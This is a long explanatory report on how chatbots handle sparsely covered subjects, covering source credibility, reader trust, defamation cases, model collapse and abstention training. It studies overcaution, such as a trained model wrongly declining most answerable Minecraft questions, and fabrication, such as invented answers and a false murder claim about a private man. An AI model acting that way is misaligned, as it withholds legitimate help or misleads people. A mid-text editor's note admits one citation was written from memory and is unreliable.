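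Grok cited no sources in 82% of its responses and Gemini cited none in 38%, so a study that rates cited sources misses much of what people read in those products' answers. The versions that Zhang and colleagues tested, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also several generations old.

Other comparisons also find that the sources differ by product. *SourceBench* (2026) scored the quality of cited pages at 89 for GPT-5, 80 for ordinary Google results and 79 for both Gemini 3 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that ChatGPT's search cited a median of three sources and favoured edited ones such as Wikipedia, Britannica and Reuters, while Google's links and summaries both included more material from ordinary users. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared chatbots with one another and found that the credibility of their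 sources depended more on the chatbot than on whether the user posed as a believer or a fact-checker.

Google's summaries look worse on medical questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that they cited commercial health publishers more often than ordinary results did, and university health systems and government health services less often. The summaries left out 56% of the sites in Google's top five results. Commercial publishers can be accurate, but someone who reads the summary instead of clicking the top links misses some of the most authoritative pages.

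### Before and after a fact check

The studies above rate publishers, but Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested claims. From February 2026, its staff asked leading models about false claims and fake images just before publishing their own checks, when a search is least likely to find a rebuttal, and asked again afterwards. Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some models gave the right answer within days, often citing the new fact check, while others kept giving the wrong one.

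One test used a picture that circulated after a passenger was nearly sucked out of a Ryanair plane's window. The incident was real, but the picture of the cabin was AI-generated, and Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* explains that it doesn't match genuine photographs of the damage. Most of the models said the picture was real. There was plenty of good reporting about the incident but, at first, none about the picture, so a model could easily treat reports of the incident as evidence that the picture was real.

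The corrections suggest that a single good page can change an answer. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a more controlled test, in which researchers gave models summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The best set-up's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 out of 1. The summaries more or less contained the answers, so the result shows how much a rebuttal helps once somebody has written it. Nobody will ever check most claims about obscure people and places, so the result offers little reassurance about those.

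The 39 errors Full Fact reported can't be turned into an error rate without the number of questions asked. Fact-checkers also choose claims that are false and spreading, so these were hard cases. A person using a search engine on the same morning would have found no rebuttal either. Ordinary search also handles new falsehoods badly. In experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searching made people more likely to believe false articles.

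Full Fact's later benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found fewer problems of this kind. Staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. No chatbot repeated the main falsehood associated with the sensitive questions. The errors were more mundane, such as out-of-date figures, or rules for one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they covered all four nations. The chatbots may have done much better because official pages exist on these subjects.

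### The case that the fears are overblown

Some researchers think the worry about AI and misinformation is exaggerated. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known version of this case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that adding to the supply of misinformation should change little, because it was already plentiful before generative AI, most people consume little of it, and those who do consume it mostly seek it out.

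This is a strong argument about mass-produced propaganda, but it applies less well to chatbots' answers. Someone who asks about a local clinic isn't seeking out a dubious website, because the chatbot picks the source. Search engines pick sources too, though, and the sceptics are right that critics often compare AI products with an ideal library rather than with the sources people were already using.

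Xu and colleagues partly support the sceptics, describing Google's summaries as "performing better than its critics often claim", though worse than Google's own account of them. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher who favours using AI tools to check claims, thinks people can learn to recognise and correct the tools' errors. But he writes that the tools uncritically pull unreliable material into their answers "where coverage is sparse".

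Few people ask about any one sparsely covered subject, as the sceptics could point out, but a million obscure questions each asked ten times a year would add up to ten million answers. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since total exposure to misinformation could stay flat while the sources people find on neglected questions get worse.

### Obscure questions and permitted refusals

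None of the studies comparing chatbots with search engines isolates obscure subjects. Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used trending searches, which are nearly the opposite of obscure, and Xu and colleagues warn that rarer searches may produce different results. Aral and colleagues used more ordinary questions but didn't separate the obscure ones. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) isolated topics with almost no reliable coverage, but tested only chatbots. They found that unreliable pages reached 31% of the chatbots' answers, usually without a warning.

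These studies also don't compare chatbots that must answer with chatbots that may decline. NewsGuard's audits come closest, but the chatbots gained web search in the same year that they stopped declining to answer, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

Google doesn't show a summary for every search. Summaries appeared on only 13.7% of the searches that Xu and colleagues ran, and Google says it shows them where it has high confidence in their quality. The good credibility scores cover only the searches that Google chose to answer. If it had to summarize results for the other 86%, its sources might be worse, as the argument about forced answers predicts. The existing scores so far don't show that forcing an answer is harmless.

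A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle this question. Researchers would choose obscure questions and judge the reliability of every available page about them. They would then randomly assign people to use a page of search results, a chatbot that must answer, or the same chatbot with permission to decline. People whose chatbot declined could search for themselves. The researchers would count how many people in each group saw an unreliable claim without a warning. Until then, the claim that forced answers spread weak sources further than a search engine would is only a reasonable guess.

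---

**Note to the editor, not for print**

- **NPR test left out:** The researcher said the npr.org original was refused as "not to be used" under any address, and asked you whether that bars the Michigan Public copy. I saw no answer, so I didn't use it. The sentence about this test in the data voids section may need the same decision.
- **Source to check:** I cited *Misinformation reloaded?* from memory, with no page behind it.
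- **Corrections needed:** "I would not put much weight on that ranking" should read "That ranking deserves little weight." Some later mentions of Xu, Aral, Zhang and Full Fact also lack their markers.

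## Effects on readers, little-known people and later information

The number of people who see a false claim doesn't measure its effects, because a reader may disbelieve it, act on it, or post it where a later system will find it. Experiments show that readers are poor at telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, and that its wording influences them when they can't check the facts. The evidence of harm to little-known people comes mostly from individual cases. The most pessimistic prediction is that errors will feed back into training and crowd out rare knowledge, but this still rests on theory and small laboratory models.

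### Fact checks from a model that isn't sure

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2024) describes an experiment that Yang and Menczer helped to run before their audit of news sites. The 2,159 American participants saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw only the headlines. A second also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each one, a third could click to see it, and a fourth saw a fact check written by a person.

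ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and expressed doubt about the other two. It identified three of the 20 true headlines as true, called four false and expressed doubt about 13.

The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Human fact checks raised discernment by 18 points. ChatGPT's fact checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance, but their effect was clearer in two cases. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 points when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.12 points when ChatGPT's verdict was uncertain.

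The rise suggests that abstention isn't always harmless. When ChatGPT was unsure, it often said first that the claim was possible and then that it had no information, and some readers may have taken the first part as mild support. Forcing a verdict wouldn't have been an easy fix, though, because prompts that allowed only "true" or "false" didn't improve ChatGPT's overall accuracy.

One effect rests on only four headlines and the other on only two. The comparison with human fact checks is also a bit unfair to ChatGPT. The human checks always gave a correct, definite verdict and described the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT gave no verdict on 15 of the 40 headlines. The version tested was also from early 2023 and had no web search.

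### Confident wording and trust

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches the reader. Participants saw a model's answer with its explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The figure was 75% to 78% for the models' own probabilities, but only 59% to 60% for the participants' estimates.

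In a second experiment, the models had to begin their responses with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", whatever their internal confidence. People trusted the responses more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them spot errors.

In cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging the answers. But they didn't choose more right answers on the multiple-choice questions, because they mostly had no better answer to switch to. Similarly, an "I'm not sure" helps someone asking about an obscure museum only if they can find the information elsewhere.

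Hedged wording can still prevent mistakes. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged a model's moves in a puzzle task. They accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the model's messages were generic and 36.4% when the messages were hedged. In an exploratory version, where messages were hedged when the model's measured uncertainty crossed a threshold, they accepted 50.2%. So hedging helped less when it depended on the model's own uncertainty signals, which are weak or misplaced for many obscure subjects.

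The form of the warning matters too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting its errors. General warnings may also do little. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that they lowered people's trust in models for health information but left people just as confident in their decisions about when to rely on one.

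### Learning whom to trust without feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience which chatbots deserve trust. They used 30 short questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Students in a trial run got only 47% of these two-option questions right. Participants answered all 30, discussed five of them with an AI assistant, and then answered those five again. They didn't know that the researchers had instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

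| | Followed an always-right assistant | Followed an always-wrong assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

People quickly learned to ignore the bad assistant when they got feedback, but showed no sign of learning otherwise. Without feedback, the bad assistant was at least as persuasive as the good one. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

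This may be the experiment on readers most relevant to the argument about obscure subjects, although it didn't use any. People quickly notice when a chatbot gets the answer to a popular question wrong, such as last night's football score. But a reader who is given the wrong founding year for a village brass band may never find out, and so keeps trusting the chatbot. However, the assistants in this experiment were instructed to persuade, and an ordinary chatbot answering a factual question usually isn't.

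References can increase readers' trust even when nobody checks them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans identical text, presented either as an AI answer or as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the text less when they thought AI had written it. Adding reference links raised trust again, and raised it just as much when the links were broken or invented. A weak source may therefore make an answer more credible just by being listed under it.

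### A month of checking news with a chatbot

Even accurate help might leave readers less able to judge the next story alone. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged some news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 21 points while they used it.

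The widely reported result is a 15.3-point fall in unassisted performance. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, a June 2026 MIT News account of the study, describes it as a fall of 15 points "compared to before the study started". The paper is more precise, comparing items that people judged just after using the chatbot in week 4 with items they judged at the same point in week 0.

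Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone used the chatbot, is a better test of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence explains at least part of the steeper fall. Every participant used the chatbot, so we can't tell how a group without one would have changed. The study is decent evidence that people didn't learn to spot fake news from a month of such conversations, but much weaker evidence that they got worse at it.

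The researchers had also removed the six news items, out of 55, that their system got wrong, so participants were relying on an unusually reliable chatbot. Nobody could screen out mistakes this way for a subject with almost no coverage.

### People with a thin record

A language model is more likely to misdescribe someone who appears in few documents, because it has stored little about them and may use details from the life of a famous person with the same name. Retrieval helps only if it finds a reliable page about the right person.

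The same shortage makes the error harder to correct. Suppose that 5,000 web pages mention a senator and three mention a retired county judge. If someone posts one page accusing the senator of taking bribes and another accusing the judge, the accusation appears on one of 5,001 pages about the senator but one of four about the judge. Reporters will probably look into the claim about the senator. The judge has no press office, and fact-checkers are unlikely to look into the claim.

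The judge may not know about the accusation. A newspaper prints the same story for all its readers, but a chatbot shows its answer only to the person who asked, and may answer the next person differently. If an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant, gets a false answer and quietly picks someone else, the applicant won't know there is anything to complain about.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT about himself. It replied, falsely, that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, arguing that OpenAI had broken the European rule that personal data must be accurate. By then ChatGPT was searching the web for people's names and no longer produced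 the story. Noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model, which is hard to check because a network's parameters have no entry for Holmen that anyone could look up and correct.

A German case involved two little-known local publishers. So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google's AI Overviews had falsely linked them to scams. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, the court treated the summaries as Google's own words, which makes the company liable for false claims in them. Google was contesting the ruling in June 2026. If the ruling stands, its reasoning could extend to other companies whose products write answers, and a little-known business would have someone to hold responsible for a false accusation even when no website had made it.

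The best-known American plaintiff, Robby Starbuck, is a conservative activist with a large following who is well able to defend himself. He sued Google over false statements its AI had made about him. Google tried to have the case thrown out but failed in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Fox News' *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google* (2026) reported that a Delaware judge let his emotional distress claims go forward to discovery, when the two sides must exchange evidence.

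In an American defamation suit, a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, while a private person can usually win by showing carelessness. But a private person must first discover the statement, show that somebody else read it and pay for a lawyer. Three cases can't establish how often chatbots misdescribe little-known people, and court records will probably undercount these errors, since the people with the least written about them are the least likely to sue.

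### Knowledge that isn't in English

A well-documented subject can still be obscure to a model because the documents are not in English. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, compared what 27 models wrote about historical events and public figures with the English and local-language Wikipedia articles on them. For five of eight countries outside the United States, the models' claims matched the English articles significantly more than the local-language ones. The claims did not match the local-language articles significantly more for any country.

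The models were writing in English, so some tilt is unsurprising. The comparison used only languages whose Wikipedias are among the 20 with the most active users, so the gap is probably wider for languages with a few thousand speakers online.

Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review in 2025 that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, some of them by pasting in machine translations. One article listed Canada's population as 41. Kenneth Wehr, who took over running the site, deleted almost everything. When a language has so little text online, Wikipedia can be a large part of what a translation system learns from, so bad translations on the site can make the next system's translations worse. Few fluent speakers have the time to correct them.

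### From an answer back to the web

The Greenlandic articles are one example of a feedback loop that could affect any subject with little written about it. The evidence is much stronger for some steps in the loop than for others.

| Link in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model gives a false answer about an obscure subject | Observed often |
| Someone publishes the answer on a web page | Observed in individual cases; frequency unknown |
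| A search system finds the page and repeats the error | Observed in individual cases |
| A developer trains a later model on the page | Likely, but hard to confirm because most training data is secret |
| Training on model output removes rare content | Observed in small laboratory models; modelled mathematically |
| The range of information available to the public shrinks | Conjectured |

The first three links make a short loop that needs no training. In 2023, a website called Emergent Mind posted a ChatGPT answer claiming that no African country begins with the letter K. Google then displayed that text as a highlighted answer above the ordinary search results. Millions of pages mention Kenya, so people spotted the mistake and laughed at it. An equally wrong statement about a county judge could stay up for years. The loop can also be fast. Germain's hot-dog ranking reached chatbots within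 a day.

In the longer loop, a model's errors enter the training data of later models, but a single error will probably not be learned. If a fact that appears on only one page is too rare for a model to learn, the same should apply whether it is true or false. If a model invents a different birthday for someone each time it is asked, no single date will appear often in the data.

Consistent errors, such as confusing an obscure novelist with a famous namesake, are more worrying. If enough people publish the same wrong answer, it could become more common in text than the truth. Nobody seems to have traced a particular error from one model's answer into the parameters of the next model.

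### Losing the rare facts first

The long loop can also do damage without any false statements, because a rare fact may simply go unmentioned. Suppose that a model perfectly reproduces the frequency of every fact in its training text, and that developers train the next model only on a million statements from the first. A fact that makes up one statement in a million will appear once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is

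(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

Once a fact is missing, no later generation can recover it from that text. If each new model trains only on a million statements from the one before, the losses build up like this:

| Average mentions at the start | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 | Lost after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost none | almost none | almost none |

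Real models should lose more than this, because they don't store a fact after one mention.

Shumailov and colleagues found this pattern in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second model on the first one's output, and kept repeating the process. They call the result *model collapse*. The models first lose the rare parts of the original data, and later their output barely resembles it. The decline was much milder when each generation also trained on a tenth of the original text.

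That last result is the main reason to doubt that the same thing will happen to commercial models. Developers keep older web data when they train new models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that replacing the original data with model output in each generation led to collapse, while adding model output to the original data kept the errors within a fixed limit.

Accumulation doesn't fully protect obscure subjects. If model-written text doubles the size of the web and never mentions the brass band, the band's one page still exists, but its share of the text is halved. Diluting the training text with junk sharply reduced how much Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored, but that junk was artificial, so the result may not apply to chatbot prose. A developer could also counter the dilution by filtering out model output or repeating the rare pages.

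### Are newer models already narrower?

If the loop were already shrinking what models pass on, newer models should produce a smaller range of claims. Wright and colleagues offer the broadest test of this. They gave each model 200 writing prompts on each of 155 topics, split the 1.7 million responses into 69.5 million separate claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. *Epistemic diversity* is their name for the variety of those claims. They calculated it as

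D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims that belong to group i. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If it makes one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each, D is about 1.2, although all four still appear.

Diversity has mostly risen since 2023 in three of the four model families tested, whereas collapse would have reduced it. Li, who tested models on obscure facts, also found no decline over time in what models of a given size had stored.

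Nearly all the models still produced less variety than the top 20 Google results for the same topic. Models working from stored knowledge scored about 1,055 for variety on average, and retrieval added about 739. The Google results scored about 1,311 higher than the models without retrieval, but the margin of error is nearly as large as that difference.

Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, even though they store more obscure facts. A model doesn't tend to write everything it has stored, and even large models often give only the dominant account of a disputed point. Smaller models may also have scored higher by making up claims, such as a new birthday each time, because Wright and colleagues counted different claims without checking whether they were true.

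Retrieval also helped some topics more than others. Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the United States, and American topics were among those that gained most. Retrieval added more for countries with more varied search results (a correlation of 0.73). The researchers worry that the benefit could vanish if model-written pages come to dominate search results, but this is a conjecture. They also chose only topics with a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article, so the encouraging trend they found may not extend to subjects without an article.

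## Declining, searching and labelling as remedies

A developer can reduce errors by letting a model decline to answer, giving it pages to read, or labelling which publishers deserve trust. Declining addresses the falsehoods a model states when it is made to answer without the facts. Searching addresses how little it stores about obscure subjects, and labelling addresses its inability to tell weak sources from strong ones. Declining is the most dependable remedy on obscure subjects, because searching needs somebody to have written a good page and labelling needs somebody to have rated the publisher. But declining also withholds answers the model would have got right.

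### Rewarding "I don't know"

Asking models to be careful often has little effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer on maths, medical or science questions. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. Kalai and colleagues had more success with open rubrics, which also state the penalty, but their models still guessed too often.

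The alternative is to change the training, since reinforcement learning usually gives declining to answer the same low reward as a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Its algorithm samples several replies to each question and trains the model to favour those that score above the group's average.

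Suppose a model gives six wrong answers and two refusals to an obscure question. If refusals and wrong answers both score −1, all eight replies score the same and the model learns nothing. The new reward scores refusals 0, so the average is −0.75 and the refusals, being above average, become more likely. If the model instead gives five right answers, which score +1 each, one wrong answer and two refusals, the average is 0.5 and the refusals become less likely. The new reward therefore favours declining only where wrong answers outnumber right ones.

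Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and tested it on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved pages to read.

| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Trained for accuracy alone | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained with 0 for declining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with training for accuracy alone, the new reward led to 20 fewer wrong answers and about 4 fewer right ones per 100 questions. On the hardest questions, which almost no version could answer, the model trained with the new reward declined 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. The version trained for accuracy alone was wrong on nearly all of them. These questions are probably the closest match to questions about obscure subjects, although the test doesn't rate questions by how popular their subjects are.

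Larger penalties for wrong answers reduce errors, but they also lose more and more right answers. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on maths problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lost about one right answer per 100 problems. Raising it from 1 to 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75% but lost about 25 more right answers per 100. The second increase is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 declined to answer any of them.

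Researchers disagree about whether a fixed reward is stable. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding correct answers with 1, declining with 0 and wrong answers with −1 can make a model decline far too often, because most of the groups of answers that teach it about declining contain only wrong answers and refusals. Wei and colleagues found that a reward of 0 for declining worked better than a bonus or a penalty. For models that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a reward that depends on how likely an earlier version of the model was to answer each question correctly. This reward also changes if the model starts refusing too much or too little.

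Some new training methods still discourage refusals. The method in *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) penalises refusals as much as wrong answers, and rewards sentences whose subject and object often appear together in Wikipedia. This is a reasonable clue to accuracy. Of the sentences the researchers checked by hand, 81% were correct when the pair appeared together at least 20 times, compared with 24% when it never did. The method raised accuracy on all five of the paper's main tests, including PopQA, which has many obscure subjects. But a true sentence about a village brass band would lose as many points as an invented one if the band never appeared in Wikipedia.

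### Refusing questions it could have answered

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) measured the downside of caution with questions about the video game Minecraft. They gave models pages from a fan-written wiki as it stood in March 2025. The wiki contained the answers to 700 of the questions, and the other 300 were about features it did not cover until later.

Researchers trained one small model to decline questions it could not answer from the pages it was given. It declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. If someone asked it 100 questions, 90 of them answerable, it would rightly decline about 9 of the other 10 at those rates. It would also wrongly decline about 51 of the 90, and most people would stop using it as a result.

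A developer can also check a model's answers externally, without changing the model. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared this with instructing the model to abstain when it lacked evidence. The external check blocked answers that varied between attempts or had little in common with the supplied text. The test used three older OpenAI models and only 50 questions, ten of each of five types.

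Ten of the questions came with a demand for a confident reply but had no answer in the supplied text, and GPT-4o mini made up answers to five of them. When instructed to abstain, it made up none, so a developer's instruction can counteract pressure from a user. But the instruction also made it decline one of the ten answerable questions. The outside check blocked no answers to the answerable questions, but it let through seven of ten answers to questions on which two sources disagreed. The model had picked one source and repeated it consistently, which made the answer look well supported. A check on the model's internal activity, like the classifier Nguyen and colleagues built, might catch different errors.

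A refusal does less harm if it helps the person find the answer. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model to explain what was missing from unanswerable questions, such as a maths problem that never defines one of its variables. The model received 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if its explanation identified the missing information. On these questions it performed about as well as much larger models.

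The model's reward would need to change for obscure facts. The model lost a point for declining an answerable question and nothing for a wrong answer, which would teach it to guess when asked what year a museum opened. A better reward for such questions would give credit for sending the person to the museum's website or the county archive. The training would also have to check that the source exists, because a model can invent an archive as easily as a date.

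### What a search can supply

Retrieval gives a model facts it never stored, but only if somebody has published them. If the only page about a herbal tea belongs to the company selling it, searching gives the model the company's claims and nothing to compare them with. Adaptive retrieval, which searches only when a subject is unpopular, has the same limitation.

Retrieved pages can help a model recognise that it doesn't have an answer, even when the pages don't contain one. Thakur and colleagues found that, without retrieval, models admitted they couldn't answer 17.1% of unanswerable questions on average. With five retrieved passages, they did so for 56.4%. When the models could search up to two more times, the figure fell to 46.4%, while their score on answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%).

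One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the retrieved pages covered only older kinds of armour. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the pages didn't give the number. Qwen3 32B said that the item didn't exist and so provided no protection. Llama 3.3 70B, which was not given the pages, made up a value of eight.

Qwen's mistake could easily happen with obscure subjects on the web. A model that finds nothing about a village band may tell its members that the band doesn't exist. Further searching can also turn up something similar but irrelevant. GPT-OSS 120B first declined to answer a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, then searched again and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. That passage at least came from a carefully maintained wiki, but an extra search on the open web might find something unrelated, such as the tea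 company.

Good evidence makes a much larger difference than more searching. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, had 15 models predict which of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", each of about 6,000 claims had received. This is the experiment behind the PolitiFact result mentioned earlier, and Yang and Menczer worked on it too. The researchers compared models working alone with models that could reason at length, search the web, or read summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles. Here are the F1 scores for three models, averaged over the six ratings:

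| Model | Alone | With web search | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Across all the models, the summaries more than tripled the average score, while reasoning added only 0.06. Web search helped OpenAI's models a lot, but Gemini rarely cited pages and did slightly worse with it. When the search version of GPT-4o mini also received the summaries, it scored 0.81, lower than the ordinary version scored with the summaries alone.

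The test favoured the curated database. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the six summaries given to a model included the one about the claim being tested 98% of the time. PolitiFact's articles were also on the open web, and GPT-4o's search version linked to the exact article in 46% of its replies. Nearly 99% of the cited sources had good reliability ratings, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. Professionals had already investigated these claims, so the test did not cover data voids.

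The few cases in which the right summary was missing are more relevant to obscure subjects. The models could answer "Not enough information", but DeVerna and colleagues found that they were poor at choosing it when it was the right answer, so curated evidence doesn't remove the need to train models to decline. Curating evidence also takes a lot of human work. PolitiFact took about 17 years to publish some 25,000 fact checks.

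### Scores beside the links

Labels can help when good and bad pages both exist and the reader or the model can't distinguish them. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 24% of Americans who got news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true.

In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would show its ratings beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. Subscribers see a score of 15 out of 100 and a warning to "proceed with maximum caution" next to a link to TASS, the Russian state news agency. The extension costs $4.95 a month and covers more than 13,000 sites. Novaknown points out that neither chatbot has the warnings built in, so readers have to install the extension to see them.

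The extension doesn't change which pages the chatbot reads or what it writes, so a reader who never looks at the links gets no benefit. NewsGuard's announcement includes no test of whether the scores change what readers believe. The scores could be useful for answers like those in its later election audit, where 7.7% of the chatbots' answers named a partisan site as their only source in the text. But the extension can't warn about a site that nobody has rated, and fake local papers can appear faster than journalists can review them.

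Developers can also use ratings to limit a model's sources. In June, NewsGuard (2026) launched a chatbot that answers only from 12,000 publishers that its journalists have vetted. This kind of filter would exclude an unrated hoax site, so the reader wouldn't have to notice a warning. A milder option is to give the model the ratings and let it weigh them. That might work poorly without extra training, because the models that Schuster and colleagues tested often favoured repeated claims over claims from better sources.

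Automated ratings could cover far more sites. Eldifrawi and colleagues, whose system rates outlets from their articles, recommend giving it more than eight recent ones. A working newspaper can supply that many fairly easily, but a museum or a clinic may never publish that many, and a hoax site can mislead readers with only one.

### Warning about the question

Some warnings apply to a whole search rather than one publisher. Google announced in 2022 that it would put a notice above search results when its systems had little confidence in their overall quality. It had already introduced a notice for news events whose results were changing quickly. These warnings respond to the premise that weak sources make up a larger share of the results on thinly covered questions. They add no good pages, but they alert readers that good pages are scarce, which boyd says early search engines never did.

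A chatbot could do the same by beginning its answer with "I found only one page about this, and it belongs to the company selling the tea". This would be more useful than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes, because it applies to this answer and gives a reason to doubt it. But the system would have to recognise the void, and counting pages isn't enough, because twenty copies of a false story look like good coverage unless the system detects that they share a source. A reader might also take the absence of a warning to mean the results are sound.

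### What happens to the small publisher

The main objection to this caution is that it puts publishers at a disadvantage for being unknown. A new local paper has no rating, few links and little text about it in any model's training data. If chatbots avoid it, fewer people read it and fewer sites mention it, so it stays unknown. This hurts an honest paper, which needs to build a reputation under one name, more than a hoax site, which can change its name and start again.

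The objection is strongest against filters that exclude every unrated site. The unrated sites that Google's summaries cite include companies' own websites, which are often the best source for opening times or the guarantee on a discontinued product. With such a filter, a chatbot would answer fewer ordinary questions, and the largest publishers would gain readers without doing anything to earn them.

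Automated rating could help, since a computer can assess a newspaper that no journalist has time to review. In Eldifrawi and colleagues' system, page design had no influence on the rating and a ranking based on incoming links had almost none, so sites didn't lose much for being plain or obscure. But the system has trouble with original reporting that nobody else can confirm, and it works only in English. The PolitiFact study also left out 55 fact checks in Spanish because its software couldn't process them reliably. Publishers in smaller languages would probably wait longest for a fair rating.

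Another reply is that a chatbot should be more cautious when a false claim could do more harm. Suppose that 70% of the claims on unrated sites are true. If a false concert time does as much harm as a true one does good, the chatbot should repeat any that is more than 50% likely to be true, so it can pass on one from an unrated site. If a false medical claim does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 90%, and the chatbot shouldn't repeat a medical claim from that site. This policy would let the chatbot repeat a small newspaper's events listings, but it would hold back the newspaper's most valuable work, such as a report that the council hid a safety problem.

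Attribution is a better compromise. A chatbot can write that the Ashcombe Courier, a new local paper, reports a safety problem, and add that it found no other coverage. The paper gets a link and credit, and readers learn how much evidence there is. The objection is a good reason to keep unknown publishers visible, but it does little to justify presenting their claims as established facts. The same wording would also give a hoax site some publicity. That seems acceptable if it keeps new papers visible, except perhaps when a claim could ruin a private person or lead someone to take a dangerous medicine.

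### One question about a clinic

In the earlier example, the invented town of Ashcombe has an honest new paper, the Courier, and a machine-written imitation of it, the Herald. The Herald runs a false story that inspectors have closed the local clinic, and another site copies it word for word. A patient asks a chatbot whether the clinic has closed.

If the chatbot has no web access and is allowed to decline, it replies that it has no current information and suggests ringing the clinic or checking with the health regulator. The patient avoids the false story but has to find the answer themselves. The same caution might also make the chatbot decline to explain how clinic inspections work, which it could have explained well.

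If the chatbot searches, its answer depends on what is online. If it finds the regulator's inspection record, it can correctly answer that the clinic is open. If the record isn't online, the search may find only the Herald's story and the copy, and a model could easily repeat a claim that it finds on two pages.

Labels don't help much here. Neither site has a rating, so a browser extension shows the patient nothing. A chatbot limited to vetted publishers would exclude the Herald, but it would also exclude any Courier report that the clinic was open. An automated rater might even score the Herald well because of its copied weather forecasts.

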